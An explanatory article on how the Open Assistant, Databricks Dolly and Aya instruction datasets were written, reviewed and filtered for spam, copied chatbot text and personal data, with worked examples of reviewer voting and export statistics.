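# Crowdsourced instruction datasets for open assistants: quality control, spam removal and personal-data filtering

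## What volunteers write for an open assistant, and what must be checked

A crowdsourced instruction dataset is a collection of requests (prompts) and answers (responses) that many people have written so that developers can train a language model to do what its users ask. In 2023 and early 2024, three projects published large datasets of this kind under licences that let anyone reuse them. Internet volunteers wrote Open Assistant, employees of one software company wrote Databricks Dolly, and fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote Aya. Most of these people had never done such work, and some of what they submitted was useless, false or copied, or revealed private information. Each project had to decide what to keep, repair or discard.

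### From predicting text to following requests

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it doesn't make it answer questions. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", a pretrained model may well continue with more quiz questions, since quiz questions on web pages tend to come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting a web page and that of doing what a user wants, helpfully and safely.

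Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset (here the instruction dataset), closes much of the gap. The model reads a prompt and predicts the written response token by token. Wherever it gave the actual next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. After some thousands of examples, the model responds to requests by answering them. The procedure doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so a false or rude example changes the weights just as a careful one does.

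Ouyang's team at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 this way on about 13,000 prompts, with responses that hired labelers had written. They then collected rankings. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, labelers saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and put them in order. On these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a model that predicts which of several responses people prefer. It gives each response a single score r, and only the differences between scores carry meaning:

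P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one leads by one point, the model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Ranking also produces many comparisons at once, because an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairs. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the fine-tuned model towards responses that score well.

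The result, InstructGPT, is why so many people wanted data like this. Labelers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A fairly modest amount of human writing and ranking had more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size, at least on the kind of prompts OpenAI's customers sent.

### Why open projects collected their own text

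Such data was hard to get outside a few companies in early 2023. Databricks (2023), a data-software company, noted that Google and others had responded to ChatGPT with their own proprietary instruction-following models. Companies continued to keep the data private. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) could not give a size for the human-written dataset behind Meta's Llama 2 when they compared the main instruction datasets in *Aya Dataset*.

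Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) complained in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that most open instruction datasets came from querying language models automatically, and that a fixed list of instruction types limited their complexity, creativity and quality. The best known of these datasets was Alpaca, 52,000 items that a Stanford team generated through OpenAI's API.

Databricks trained its first Dolly model on the same Alpaca dataset for $30. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), people then most often asked whether they could use the model commercially. The answer was "probably not!", because the dataset contained ChatGPT output and OpenAI's terms of service are meant to stop anyone from using that output to build a competing model. Those terms did not apply to text that people had written themselves.

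The Aya group saw a gap in language coverage. Alpaca was entirely English, and the multilingual datasets of the time relied heavily on templates or machine translation. Singh and colleagues argue that translated prompts introduce translation errors and often miss the cultural setting of the people who will use the model.

### The three projects

The Open Assistant dataset, released in 2023, contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers took part. They submitted 152,867 of the messages, and the other 8,576 were synthetic. The messages form conversation trees, in which a prompt can have several alternative replies and each reply can have replies of its own. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete at release, and 52,159 contained only an opening prompt.

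Databricks Dolly contains about 15,000 English prompt-response pairs, which the company's staff wrote in March and April 2023. Databricks counted more than 5,000 contributors, while its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, put the number at close to 5,000 in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*. He said they were spread across 40 countries and were mostly men, with very few doctors or musicians.

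Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, released the Aya Dataset in February 2024 after leading a year-long effort to build it. The dataset has 204,114 prompts with responses in 65 languages, with only about 2% in English, and 2,997 people in 119 countries registered to contribute. The project built the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million items, by fitting existing datasets into templates and translating them, so its size is a poor measure of how much volunteers wrote.

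The average number of items per person varied widely between projects, from about three per Databricks employee to eleven per Open Assistant volunteer and 68 per registered Aya user. These averages hide large differences between contributors. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of very active people wrote a significant share of the messages in Open Assistant.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them by a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. A volunteer project instead accepts anyone who wants to contribute. Other contributors review the submissions by labelling, rating and ranking them, and a few trusted moderators can delete them. Dolly falls between the two, since Databricks knew who its writers were but had not hired them to write training data. The company kept its instructions short so that people would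 finish the tasks, and says in the dataset card that this may have reduced rigour.

A third source is donated chat logs, which are real conversations with a chatbot that users agreed to have published for research. Of these collections, recent training mixes draw most heavily on WildChat. The users wrote the prompts and the chatbot wrote the responses. People typed those prompts to get something done, perhaps to fix a cover letter or understand a diagnosis, so they include private details that a volunteer writing an example question has no reason to mention. InstructGPT used both paid and user-supplied data. Most of its prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them that their text might be used for training, and it filtered the training prompts for personal details.

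### Whether anyone still uses them

Open models still train on volunteer-written data, though in smaller proportions and sometimes only in part. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 6,800 Open Assistant prompts and 98,597 Aya prompts in the fine-tuning data for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. WildChat supplied another 83,054. The whole mix has about 2.27 million items, so Open Assistant accounts for 0.3% of it and Aya for a little over 4%. The developers kept only the prompts from these datasets and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses to all of them.

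*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model, including 7,132 Open Assistant and 99,987 Aya examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same dataset unchanged for its own instruction-following version.

Databricks made Dolly with human-written responses so that companies could use it, and it has lasted for that reason. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) set out to assemble fine-tuning data in five European languages that companies could safely use. They rejected 45 of 59 candidate datasets, mostly because a proprietary model had written some of the content. Dolly passed, and 14,979 of its items are in the new collection, some in English and the rest in translation. The quality argument for human-written responses has weakened a good deal since 2023, but the provenance argument has held up better.

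### Five responses to one prompt

Suppose a contributor writes this prompt: "I'm in a cabin at 3,000 metres and my boiled eggs keep coming out runny. What am I doing wrong?" Five others respond. (The prompt, the responses and the person named in one of them are invented.)

| Response | What it is |
|---|---|
| "Nothing! Water boils at about 90 °C up there instead of 100 °C, so eggs cook more slowly. Give them a few extra minutes." | A good response |
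| "CHEAP FOLLOWERS click my profile!!!" | Spam |
| "Water boils hotter at altitude, so the white sets early and shields the yolk. Boil them for less time." | Sincere but wrong |
| "Cooking eggs at high altitude can be challenging due to several factors. Lower atmospheric pressure reduces the boiling point of water, which extends the required cooking time." | Copied from a chatbot |
| "Happened to us too. Ring my neighbour Marta Quill on 555-0142, she has a trick for it." | Reveals a private person's phone number |

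Spam is text that does not belong in the dataset because it is irrelevant, nonsensical or written to disrupt. Anyone can spot an advertisement posted in reply to a cooking question, but a mistaken response is harder to catch because it stays on the subject, offers a reason and is worded confidently. A reviewer who doesn't know how pressure affects boiling, and doesn't look it up, might rank a wrong explanation first. Open Assistant's guidelines used separate questions for the two problems, one about whether a message was an unrelated piece of text and another about whether a reply ignored the request or contained errors. That separation seems right, because a volunteer who gets the physics wrong needs a correction or a low rating, and treating them as a vandal could drive them away.

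The chatbot's response is accurate, and a reviewer who judged only the text would have little reason to reject it, but its source is a problem. Databricks forbade its employees to use generative AI for the task, and Open Assistant told contributors not to paste in unedited ChatGPT text. Describing a dataset as human-written when it contains a good deal of machine writing misleads its users, and the machine writing may bring back the licensing problem that the project set out to avoid. However, a reviewer can't identify the source from the text alone, because a careful person could have written those two sentences unaided.

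Marta Quill's number is personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It is also a direct identifier, a detail that can point to one person by itself, like a full name or an email address. Open Assistant's label was narrower, covering only details that were not publicly available and could reveal the identity of the user or a private third party. Her number fits both definitions. The contributor meant well, and the advice might be useful to someone in the next cabin, but the neighbour never joined the project or agreed to anything. Once other people have downloaded the dataset, deleting her number from the original does not remove it from their copies.

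### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter is any procedure that flags items for removal, whether a list of forbidden phrases, a trained classifier or a vote among reviewers. It can fail by keeping bad items or by discarding good ones, so a single score for how often it is right is not very informative. Projects can measure both failures using precision, the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall, the share of bad items that are flagged.

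If 10 of 100 responses are spam and a filter flags 12 responses, 8 of them spam, its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Removing the flagged responses leaves two pieces of spam in the dataset and discards four good responses. A filter that flags only 4 responses, all of them spam, has 100% precision but 40% recall. One that flags everything has 100% recall but 10% precision, and it removes the whole dataset. A filter that flags nothing is still right about 90 of the 100 responses, so accuracy overstates how well filters work when bad items are rare.

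Whether it is worse to delete a good message or keep a bad one depends on what is wrong with the bad one. Losing a few harmless responses is probably justified if it keeps one private phone number out of a public file. Losing as many to remove one mildly clumsy response would waste a great deal of volunteers' work. In Open Assistant, wrongly deleting one message could also remove good replies, because every reply beneath a deleted message was deleted with it.

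Both measures also assume that somebody knows which items are bad. People can mostly agree about phone numbers, but they agree much less about quality. The labelers whom OpenAI had screened and trained agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a filter for "low-quality" responses has no firm set of correct labels to be scored against.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, since a project only has to read what the filter flagged. Measuring recall means searching what the filter let through for anything it missed. If one unflagged response in a thousand still contains somebody's number, a reviewer has to read about a thousand to expect to find one.

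## How the writing is divided, assigned and rewarded

Open Assistant's web app split the writing of each conversation into separate tasks rather than asking one volunteer to write all of it. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user (the "prompter"), label a message, or rank several assistant replies to the same message. People either chose a task or let the app pick one at random, weighted towards whatever the project was short of. Because volunteers leave, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues wanted every small piece of work to be usable. If someone wrote one reply and never returned, other people could continue the conversation from it.

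Volunteers completed more than 625,000 of these tasks and submitted 152,867 messages, so roughly three-quarters of the tasks must have been labelling or ranking what other people had written.

### One prompt from submission to export

Once submitted, the invented question about runny eggs in a cabin at 3,000 metres becomes the root of a conversation tree with no other messages. Most opening prompts never received a reply. Prompts piled up because volunteers liked writing them and a good answer took more effort than a question. Open Assistant's software therefore chose a limited number of prompts at random to continue, and the others waited.

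The software also gave every tree a state, which determined which tasks it offered for that tree. *Get Message Tree State*, a documentation page from LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project, lists ten states, including one for prompts still waiting in the lottery.

If the lottery draws the egg question, its tree goes into initial review, where three volunteers label the prompt. If they find it to be spam or otherwise unsuitable, the software aborts the tree as low-grade and removes it from the dataset. The egg question passes, so its tree starts growing. Two volunteers reply as the assistant, one telling the author to boil the eggs for longer and the other recommending a pressure cooker. Each reply then gets a follow-up from a volunteer writing as the prompter. Open Assistant set no strict standard for follow-ups and mainly wanted variety, so one might ask how many extra minutes the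 eggs need while the other asks about pasta.

Each follow-up gets two assistant replies. The tree now has nine messages (the opening prompt, two replies, two follow-ups and four further replies), which is the published goal, and it moves to ranking. Volunteers compare the two assistant replies in each of three pairs, and the software collects three rankings per pair. The tree is then ready for export and can go into the released dataset.

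With three reviews per message and three rankings per pair, the nine messages in this tree require 9 writing tasks, 27 labelling tasks and 9 ranking tasks, or 45 in all. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues wanted the initial review to get special attention because a bad opening prompt wastes all the work that people build on it.

A moderator could also halt a tree partway, and the software did so automatically if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages. This rule caught prompts that were not spam but that nobody could or wanted to answer. LAION also lists a backlog of trees waiting for ranking. The software could release a tree from the backlog when a language had fewer than 20 active ranking tasks, so that people who wanted to rank had something to do. The last two states listed are for trees ready for scoring and trees whose scoring failed.

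### The settings that kept trees small

Open Assistant published the settings that controlled this growth. The project changed them during collection, and the values below were current when the paper came out.

| Setting | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trees active at once | 100 | Volunteers spreading their replies over so many prompts that few trees finish |
| Prompts waiting in the lottery | 1,000 per language | An ever-growing pile of questions that nobody will answer |
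| Depth of a tree | 5 | One long exchange using up all the replies |
| Replies to any message | 2 | A popular question attracting dozens of answers |
| Prompter replies to an assistant reply | 1 | Side conversations multiplying |
| Messages per tree | 9 (goal) | Trees that keep growing and never reach ranking |
| Unfinished tasks per person | 8 within five minutes | One person tying up work that others could do |

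The limits on depth, replies and total size work together. Without a limit on replies to the opening prompt, eight volunteers might answer the egg question and nobody would write a follow-up. Without a limit on depth, nine messages could form a single line, with no two replies to the same message to rank. Depth and reply limits alone would still allow large trees, since a tree five messages deep with two replies to each message above the last level has 31 messages. The goal of nine messages keeps trees much smaller than that.

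Small trees produce fewer of the comparisons that reward models learn from. A volunteer who ranked two replies supplied one comparison, while one of OpenAI's labelers could supply as many as 36 from a single ranking. With too few people to write replies, keeping the trees small was probably sensible, because larger trees would have meant more comparisons on fewer questions.

The settings clearly varied. The example tree in the paper by Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues has twelve messages. A limit of 1,000 waiting prompts per language would have allowed only about 35,000 across the dataset's 35 languages, but 52,159 were waiting at release.

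Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees (16.5%) were complete, but they contain 92,365 messages, or 57% of the total. Another 78% of the trees were lone prompts in the lottery. The remaining 3,370 were neither waiting nor finished, and had about five messages each. The main download, which excludes spam and deleted messages, is slightly smaller than the set of complete trees, with 10,364 trees and 88,838 messages according to OpenAssistant's dataset card.

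Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues recommend the finished trees for most purposes, including fine-tuning. They also released all the opening prompts separately, and these have proved useful even without replies. The Olmo 3 developers kept only the prompts and did not need the human replies, which had been so hard to collect. In early 2023, though, replies were scarce, and letting contributors do only what they enjoyed would have produced even more prompts.

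### Aya and Databricks divided the work differently

In Aya, the same contributor wrote both the prompt and the response in a language of their choice, preferably about the culture, history or literature of the people who speak it. Someone else could then edit the pair, and a third person could judge the edited version. Singh and colleagues took this sequence from a crowdsourcing method called find-fix-verify, in which different people spot a problem, repair it and check the repair.

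The Aya project initially filled its editing queue with about a million pairs that a translation model had produced from 19 public datasets. These gave newcomers something to edit without relying on new writing, and showed them what a prompt and response should look like. The dataset includes an edited pair only if the editor changed at least five characters, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions across the prompt and response together. This rule excludes near-duplicates such as pairs where the contributor only added a full stop.

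Volunteers mostly wrote from scratch or improved each other's writing. Of the 204,114 items, 138,844 are original pairs and 43,641 are edits of those originals. Only 7,757 came from the million translated pairs. Aya dropped any language with fewer than 50 contributions, a threshold Singh and colleagues describe as a compromise between quality and the number of people available.

Databricks had the simplest arrangement. Mike Conover, an engineer there, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Mapping the future of truly Open Models and Training Dolly for $30* that the team made Google Forms for the different kinds of task, and that Ghodsi, the chief executive, emailed thousands of employees twice a day telling them to fill the forms in.

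The forms covered eight categories:

- open questions, which call for general knowledge or an opinion
- closed questions, which a supplied passage answers
- extracting facts from a Wikipedia passage
- summarising a Wikipedia passage
- brainstorming
- classification
- creative writing, such as a poem or a love letter
- a free-form category for anything else

Employees could not take material from the web, except for Wikipedia passages in categories that called for them. According to the Databricks dataset card, Wikipedia's text carries the same share-alike licence as Dolly, so the exception probably did not hinder commercial reuse of the data.

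Halfway through the project, Databricks let employees answer questions that their colleagues had written. They had to pick only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and rephrase them before answering. This may be what Ghodsi meant when he told Tech Brew that staff were encouraged to "tweak" their peers' examples. Rephrasing a question is a much lighter step than Aya's editing, and the dataset card describes no stage at which colleagues rated or ranked the results.

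Whether the same person writes both the prompt and the answer probably affects what people ask. Someone who must also write the answer will tend to ask questions they can already answer. An Open Assistant prompt could come from a person who didn't know why the eggs were runny, which is closer to how people use an assistant. However, whoever takes up the task of answering may not know either. Databricks' late change let its employees answer some of their colleagues' questions, and the instruction to choose familiar ones limited the risk that they wouldn't know the answer.

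### What the points and prizes rewarded

These contributors' pay didn't depend on the work, so the projects used game-like rewards. Open Assistant gave points for every completed task, with more for an assistant reply than for an opening prompt. Points raised a volunteer's level and place on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A daily board gives newcomers a chance to reach the top even when the all-time leaders are too far ahead to catch.

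Awarding points for completed tasks rewards quantity, and Open Assistant tried to correct for this by holding back a significant portion of the points. The writer of an assistant reply earned more later if other people judged it not to be spam and ranked it highly, and could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. Another LAION documentation page, *Get Leaderboard*, indicates that the software tracked how many of a person's prompts and replies other volunteers had accepted, how often their replies ranked first, second or third, and how many consecutive days they had been active.

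Deferred points work well against the advertisement for cheap followers under the egg question, because nearly anyone will recognise it as an advertisement. They work less well against the confident but false explanation that water boils hotter at altitude, because its writer collects the full reward if the people ranking the replies don't know it is wrong. The system rewards replies that other volunteers approve of, and their judgement is limited by their knowledge and the time they spend.

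Reviewers had little reason to spend that time. The leaderboard separated "good" rankings from the total, but for labels it counted only how many "simple" and "full" ones a person had given. Suppose one volunteer takes fifteen minutes to look up the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres and another clicks through the form in twenty seconds because the answer sounds right. If both get the same credit, the second can earn 45 times as much in an hour. In its instructions for the task, *Classifying an assistant reply*, LAION told volunteers to skip a reply if they couldn't judge its accuracy. But points came from completing tasks, so volunteers apparently earned nothing for skipping.

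This problem also affects writers. When reviewers judge replies by how plausible they sound, the deferred points go to writers who sound plausible, and a writer who checks sources gains no advantage over one who bluffs well. It's hard to see an easy fix. Rewarding agreement between reviewers would help deter random clicking, but it would also penalise a reviewer who was the only one to look up the right answer.

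A reply's position may also have affected how much approval it received. Open Assistant showed volunteers the earlier messages in a conversation while they worked on a later one, and let them label any message in the system. A reply near the top of a conversation tree therefore had more readers, and more chances to gain approval, than an equally careful one at the end.

Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to write concise assistant replies, and rankers were supposed to ignore length. But the designers put a progress bar beneath the reply box to encourage longer messages. Many people were no doubt writing one-line answers, and the bar may have fixed that, but it rewarded padding as much as explanation.

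Aya's published rates gave two points for an original pair and up to three for an edited one, with one point each for rating the existing pair, changing the prompt and changing the response. A person who makes modest changes to both halves therefore earns more than one who writes a new pair. The higher rate for editing makes sense because Aya had a million machine-translated pairs for people to fix. Even so, original pairs outnumber edited ones in the final dataset by about two to one. Points were evidently not contributors' only motive, although the five-character rule also removed some edits from the count. Halfway through the project, Aya added a quality score to its leaderboard.

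Databricks held a contest to get its busy employees to contribute. It promised a big prize to the top 20 contributors and updated a leaderboard every night. The company had doubted it would get even 10,000 results, but it received more than 15,000 within a week and then ended the contest to protect productivity. It did not say in its announcement what the prize was or how it scored entries.

A prize for 20 people out of 5,000 gave those near the top a strong incentive and everyone else almost none, since they could see on any night that they weren't going to win. If the leaderboard counted every entry equally, it also favoured the easy categories. Conover told Latent Space that summaries were the hardest data to get because they take thought, whereas he could pick out the names in a Wikipedia passage while watching television. He thought employees had mostly behaved well anyway, since they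 wanted their own company's model to be useful. Databricks credits the leaderboard for the quick result, but employees were also getting two emails a day from their chief executive, and nobody can tell from one contest how much each contributed.

### Who ended up writing

Conover recalled from the Open Assistant paper that something like 12 volunteers had written 10% of the responses, but warned his interviewers not to rely on his memory. If he was right and meant assistant replies, they wrote about 580 each. He saw a milder imbalance among Databricks employees, and expected a project open to the whole internet to be more uneven.

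The best information on the volunteers comes from a survey that Open Assistant advertised on its Discord server. Of the 270 respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues present these figures as describing annotators in general, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. The respondents were only about 2% of the volunteers, and active Discord users were more likely to see the survey and respond. The true share of men could be lower, though probably not close to half. More than 95% of respondents were glad to have taken part, and 41% found the tasks repetitive, but volunteers who had got bored and left were unlikely to have answered.

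Aya put more effort into reaching different people. At first, users could sign in only with Discord, but Aya added Google accounts because Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries. It also built the site for phones, which 46% of users relied on. Its registered users were 68.1% male, and more than three-quarters were between 18 and 35, but Open Assistant's respondents were even younger and more male.

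Aya covered its languages far more unevenly. Malagasy has 14,597 items, the most of any language, and Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each had one person who did all the writing and editing. Singh and colleagues set no quota and attribute the gaps to a shortage of volunteers, despite what they call rigorous outreach.

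One person's habits can shape a lot of data in these conditions. Singh and colleagues found a contributor with 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic who had misunderstood the format. This person had entered part of a text as the prompt and the next part as the response, instead of a request and an answer. Adding an instruction to continue the text would have fixed each entry. The mistake was innocent and would have done little harm if an occasional contributor had made it. Repeated across thousands of entries, it can train a model to continue a user's text when it should answer, which is the habit that fine-tuning is supposed to remove.

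### Why a few writers make peer review harder

Aya relied on contributors to review the work of others in the same language, but Zulu and Sindhi each had only one person writing or editing. That person might have been excellent, and someone else could in principle have joined only to rate, but there was no second writer to notice an odd phrase or a factual mistake. A leaderboard for the language could not help either, because it had only one contributor to rank.

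Open Assistant aimed for three independent reviews of each message, so a language needed at least four active people. That minimum is not enough if one person writes most of the text. Suppose five people produce 1,000 messages in a language, with one writing 800 and the others 50 each. The other four would have to supply 2,400 reviews of the main writer's messages, or 600 each. People who found time to write 50 messages are unlikely to do 600 careful reviews. They will either leave most of the text unreviewed or rush through it, and the points encourage rushing.

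Having many contributors helps only if they can judge the text. Aya's English section had 130 contributors, more than any other language, but 95 of them were writing in a second language. Those 95 may well have caught factual errors as reliably as native speakers, but they were probably less sure whether a sentence sounded natural.

The most active volunteers also did much of the labelling and ranking, so their preferences affected which replies were rated well. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers supplied more of the annotations, and that the dataset probably over-represents their values and interests as a result.

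## How reviewers and moderators remove spam

Open Assistant's software added up volunteers' judgments of each message and acted on them automatically. Moderators handled reports and messages that broke the guidelines.

### From submission to rejection

Suppose somebody posts an advertisement for cheap followers under a question about runny eggs. The software queues the message for labelling. LAION told volunteers that in this task each reviewer sees a random message by another person. The reviewer fills in a form that asks whether the message is spam, whether tags such as wrong language or hate speech apply, and how the message rates on scales such as quality and politeness.

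A reply is spam if it has nothing to do with the prompt above it. An opening prompt has nothing above it, so LAION's *Guidelines* classed it as spam if it was "unlikely to be used to initiate a conversation with the assistant". The advertisement would be spam as a reply or an opening prompt, but the false claim about boiling water would be neither, so a reviewer who knows it is false has to mark it as a bad reply or rate its quality low.

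Reviewers had to answer the spam question every time. LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* include a request to change this, titled "Spam shouldn't be required to click every time". The full form appeared for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for only about one in ten of the follow-ups that volunteers wrote as the prompter. For the rest, reviewers saw only the compulsory questions, which saved time but probably gave them fewer chances to object for other reasons.

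After three reviews, the software accepts or rejects a message by comparing its score with a threshold of 0.6. Kilcher and colleagues published the threshold but not the formula for the score, which is also missing from the README file for OpenAssistant's server code. The simplest guess is that the score is the share of reviewers who think the message isn't spam. With three reviewers, that share can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a message would be accepted if at least two of them thought it wasn't spam.

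Quality ratings don't seem to have counted toward the score in any simple way. The sample message in *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the dataset card for OpenAssistant's second release, passed review with an average quality rating of only 0.416 out of 1 from three reviewers, none of whom marked it as spam.

Review was one of several ways in which a message or a whole tree could drop out:

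| Signal | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A score below 0.6 after three reviews | The software rejects the reply, or aborts the tree if the message is an opening prompt |
| Red flags | More than 4 on one message | The software deletes the reply, or aborts the tree if the message is an opening prompt |
| Skips | More than 25 people decline to reply to a message | The software halts the tree |
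| Guideline tags | A reviewer tags hate speech, sexual content, personal details or the wrong language | A moderator looks at the message |
| Reports | A volunteer complains on the site or the project's chat server | A moderator looks at the message |
| Trollboard | A user's messages attract many negative reactions | A moderator looks through that user's messages |

Five red flags is a fairly high threshold. One German reply recommending a piece of streaming equipment stayed in the dataset with a red flag and a thumbs-down, after three reviews had ended in its favour. The rules for flags and skips also depend on having enough users. If fewer than 26 people use the site in a language, they can never trigger the skip rule, however bad the prompt is.

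### Moderators and the Trollboard

Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, at their discretion. Deleting everything is quick and clearly right when an account has posted the same advertisement 200 times. It is too broad for a user who has written 50 decent replies and ten abusive ones, because it also removes the decent replies and anything other people wrote beneath them.

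The project had far more volunteers than moderators, so it gave moderators their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their messages. A moderator could start with the top account and read its messages together instead of handling complaints one at a time. This made it easier to recognize spam, since a single irrelevant reply may be a mistake but many from the same account are probably deliberate.

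Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective, but they give no figures, such as how many of the people near the top turned out to be trolls. They describe the ranking only as an aggregate, so it is unclear whether it accounted for how much each person had written. Suppose a volunteer has written 1,000 messages, 20 of which each drew a complaint, and a spammer has posted 15 advertisements that each drew one. The volunteer looks worse by total complaints (20 to 15), but the spammer looks far worse by the share of messages that drew complaints (100% to 2%). Anyone who opened the two accounts would see the difference, so it was sensible to use the board to choose whom to inspect and leave the punishment to a person.

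This supervision was hard to sustain. Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced in October 2023 that it was shutting down. The software developer Willison reports in *OpenAssistant is Completed* that the team admitted it could no longer justify the resources needed to run the infrastructure and the moderation teams.

### How many mistakes a majority makes

A calculation with assumed numbers, none of them from Open Assistant, shows how well three reviews can filter spam. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 are spam. Three reviewers judge each message independently, and the majority decides. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, for both spam and good messages.

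All three reviewers are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three could be wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Majority voting removes 896 of the spam messages and leaves 104. It also removes 10.4% of the 9,000 good messages, or 936.

| Reviewers per message | Majority is right | Spam left in | Good messages removed | Share of removed messages that were good |
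|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 200 | 1,800 | 69% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 104 | 936 | 51% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 58 | 521 | 36% |

With three reviewers, over half of the messages the project removes were worth keeping. Good messages outnumber spam by nine to one, so even a modest error rate on them removes more good messages than there are spam messages. The process still reduces spam from 10% of the dataset to about 1.3%.

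Going from three reviewers per message to five takes another 20,000 reviews, catches 46 more pieces of spam and keeps 415 good messages from being removed. A project could reach the same verdicts with fewer reviews by stopping work on each message as soon as three reviewers agree, because the remaining two votes can't change the result. The first three reviewers would be unanimous on 52% of the messages, and the whole batch would need about 36,300 reviews instead of 50,000.

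The large number of good messages removed in this example comes mainly from the assumption that reviewers reject good messages as often as they accept spam. People rarely mistake a sensible answer for an advertisement. If each reviewer recognised 98% of the good messages and still only 80% of the spam, a majority vote of three would remove the same 896 spam messages and only about 11 good ones.

Open Assistant's totals suggest that its reviewers wrongly rejected less than a fifth of good messages. If each reviewer had rejected a fifth of them, a majority vote would have removed at least 10.4% of all messages, even without any spam. The project deleted or rejected 9.3% of the messages in its second release, and some of those were good text with the wrong language tag.

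### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The table also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, but reviewers with similar backgrounds tend to misjudge the same messages. For example, a prompt in regional slang might look like gibberish to all three reviewers. They may also all be tempted to click "no" without reading closely when a question is compulsory and the answer is nearly always "no".

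Suppose every reviewer is wrong about the same 10% of messages and right about 89% of the others, which makes each of them right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of three reviewers is then right 86.9% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 89.0% of the time. Extra reviewers help correct careless mistakes but not mistakes that all reviewers share, so adding more of them can't raise accuracy above 90%.

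Reviewers who coordinate their votes can make the project misjudge messages they target. Each message has three reviewers, so two who vote together decide the outcome. Random assignment makes this hard to arrange in a language with many active reviewers. If five of 100 active reviewers are working together, at least two of them will be assigned to a given message about 0.6% of the time. If five of only ten are working together, this happens 50% of the time. Five accounts can also delete a reply by red-flagging it, and one person may control all five.

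When a language has only one active reviewer, a majority vote is impossible. That person can review each of the other contributors' messages only once, and nobody can review theirs, so many messages are never accepted or rejected. OpenAssistant's second release had 1,635 Korean messages, but only 24 were in finished conversation trees. Only one of the 763 Swedish messages was in a finished tree, compared with about three-quarters of the English messages.

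A shortage of people willing to write replies must account for much of that gap, since trees need replies as well as reviews. A project could accept text in small languages after a single review, but it would then have error rates like those in the first row of the table, and no second review to reveal the errors.

### What Open Assistant removed

The second release contains 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, collected up to 5 November 2023. OpenAssistant put 19,296 of the messages in a separate spam file, which it describes as containing messages with a deletion mark or a negative review result. Only 5,414 messages in the release have a deletion mark, so the other 13,882 in the spam file must have failed review without being marked as deleted. Another 1,708 trees stopped growing because their messages were poor, and 3,089 have the status "halted by moderator". The software also gave trees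 that status under the skip rule, so the total doesn't show how many a person halted.

The name "spam" is misleading for this file, since OpenAssistant notes that a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion, besides low quality. A careful answer written in Spanish while the site was set to English could end up in the same file as advertising spam, when changing the tag would have saved it. Reviewers' wrong-language flags may have counted towards the acceptance score, or moderators may have deleted such messages by hand.

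The card doesn't break the removals down by reason, so 9.3% is a poor estimate of how much real spam volunteers posted, and the true share was probably a good deal lower. In the Discord survey, 59% of respondents agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. The survey probably over-represents active volunteers.

### Deleted messages in the finished trees

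The card describes the recommended "ready" file of finished trees as free of spam and deleted messages. But the statistics beside that description list 4,376 deleted messages among the file's 135,174, about four-fifths of all the deleted messages in the release. They also show that 129,517 of the file's messages were accepted and 5,657 (4.2%) were not.

The most likely cause is how the team exported the data. OpenAssistant explains in its notes on the file format that filtering by properties such as deletion or spam produces a list of individual messages, while exporting all the trees in a given state produces whole trees. The ready file contains whole trees, so the team probably selected trees in the finished state and didn't filter the messages inside them. A finished tree can easily include a deleted reply, because the rest of the conversation continues without it.

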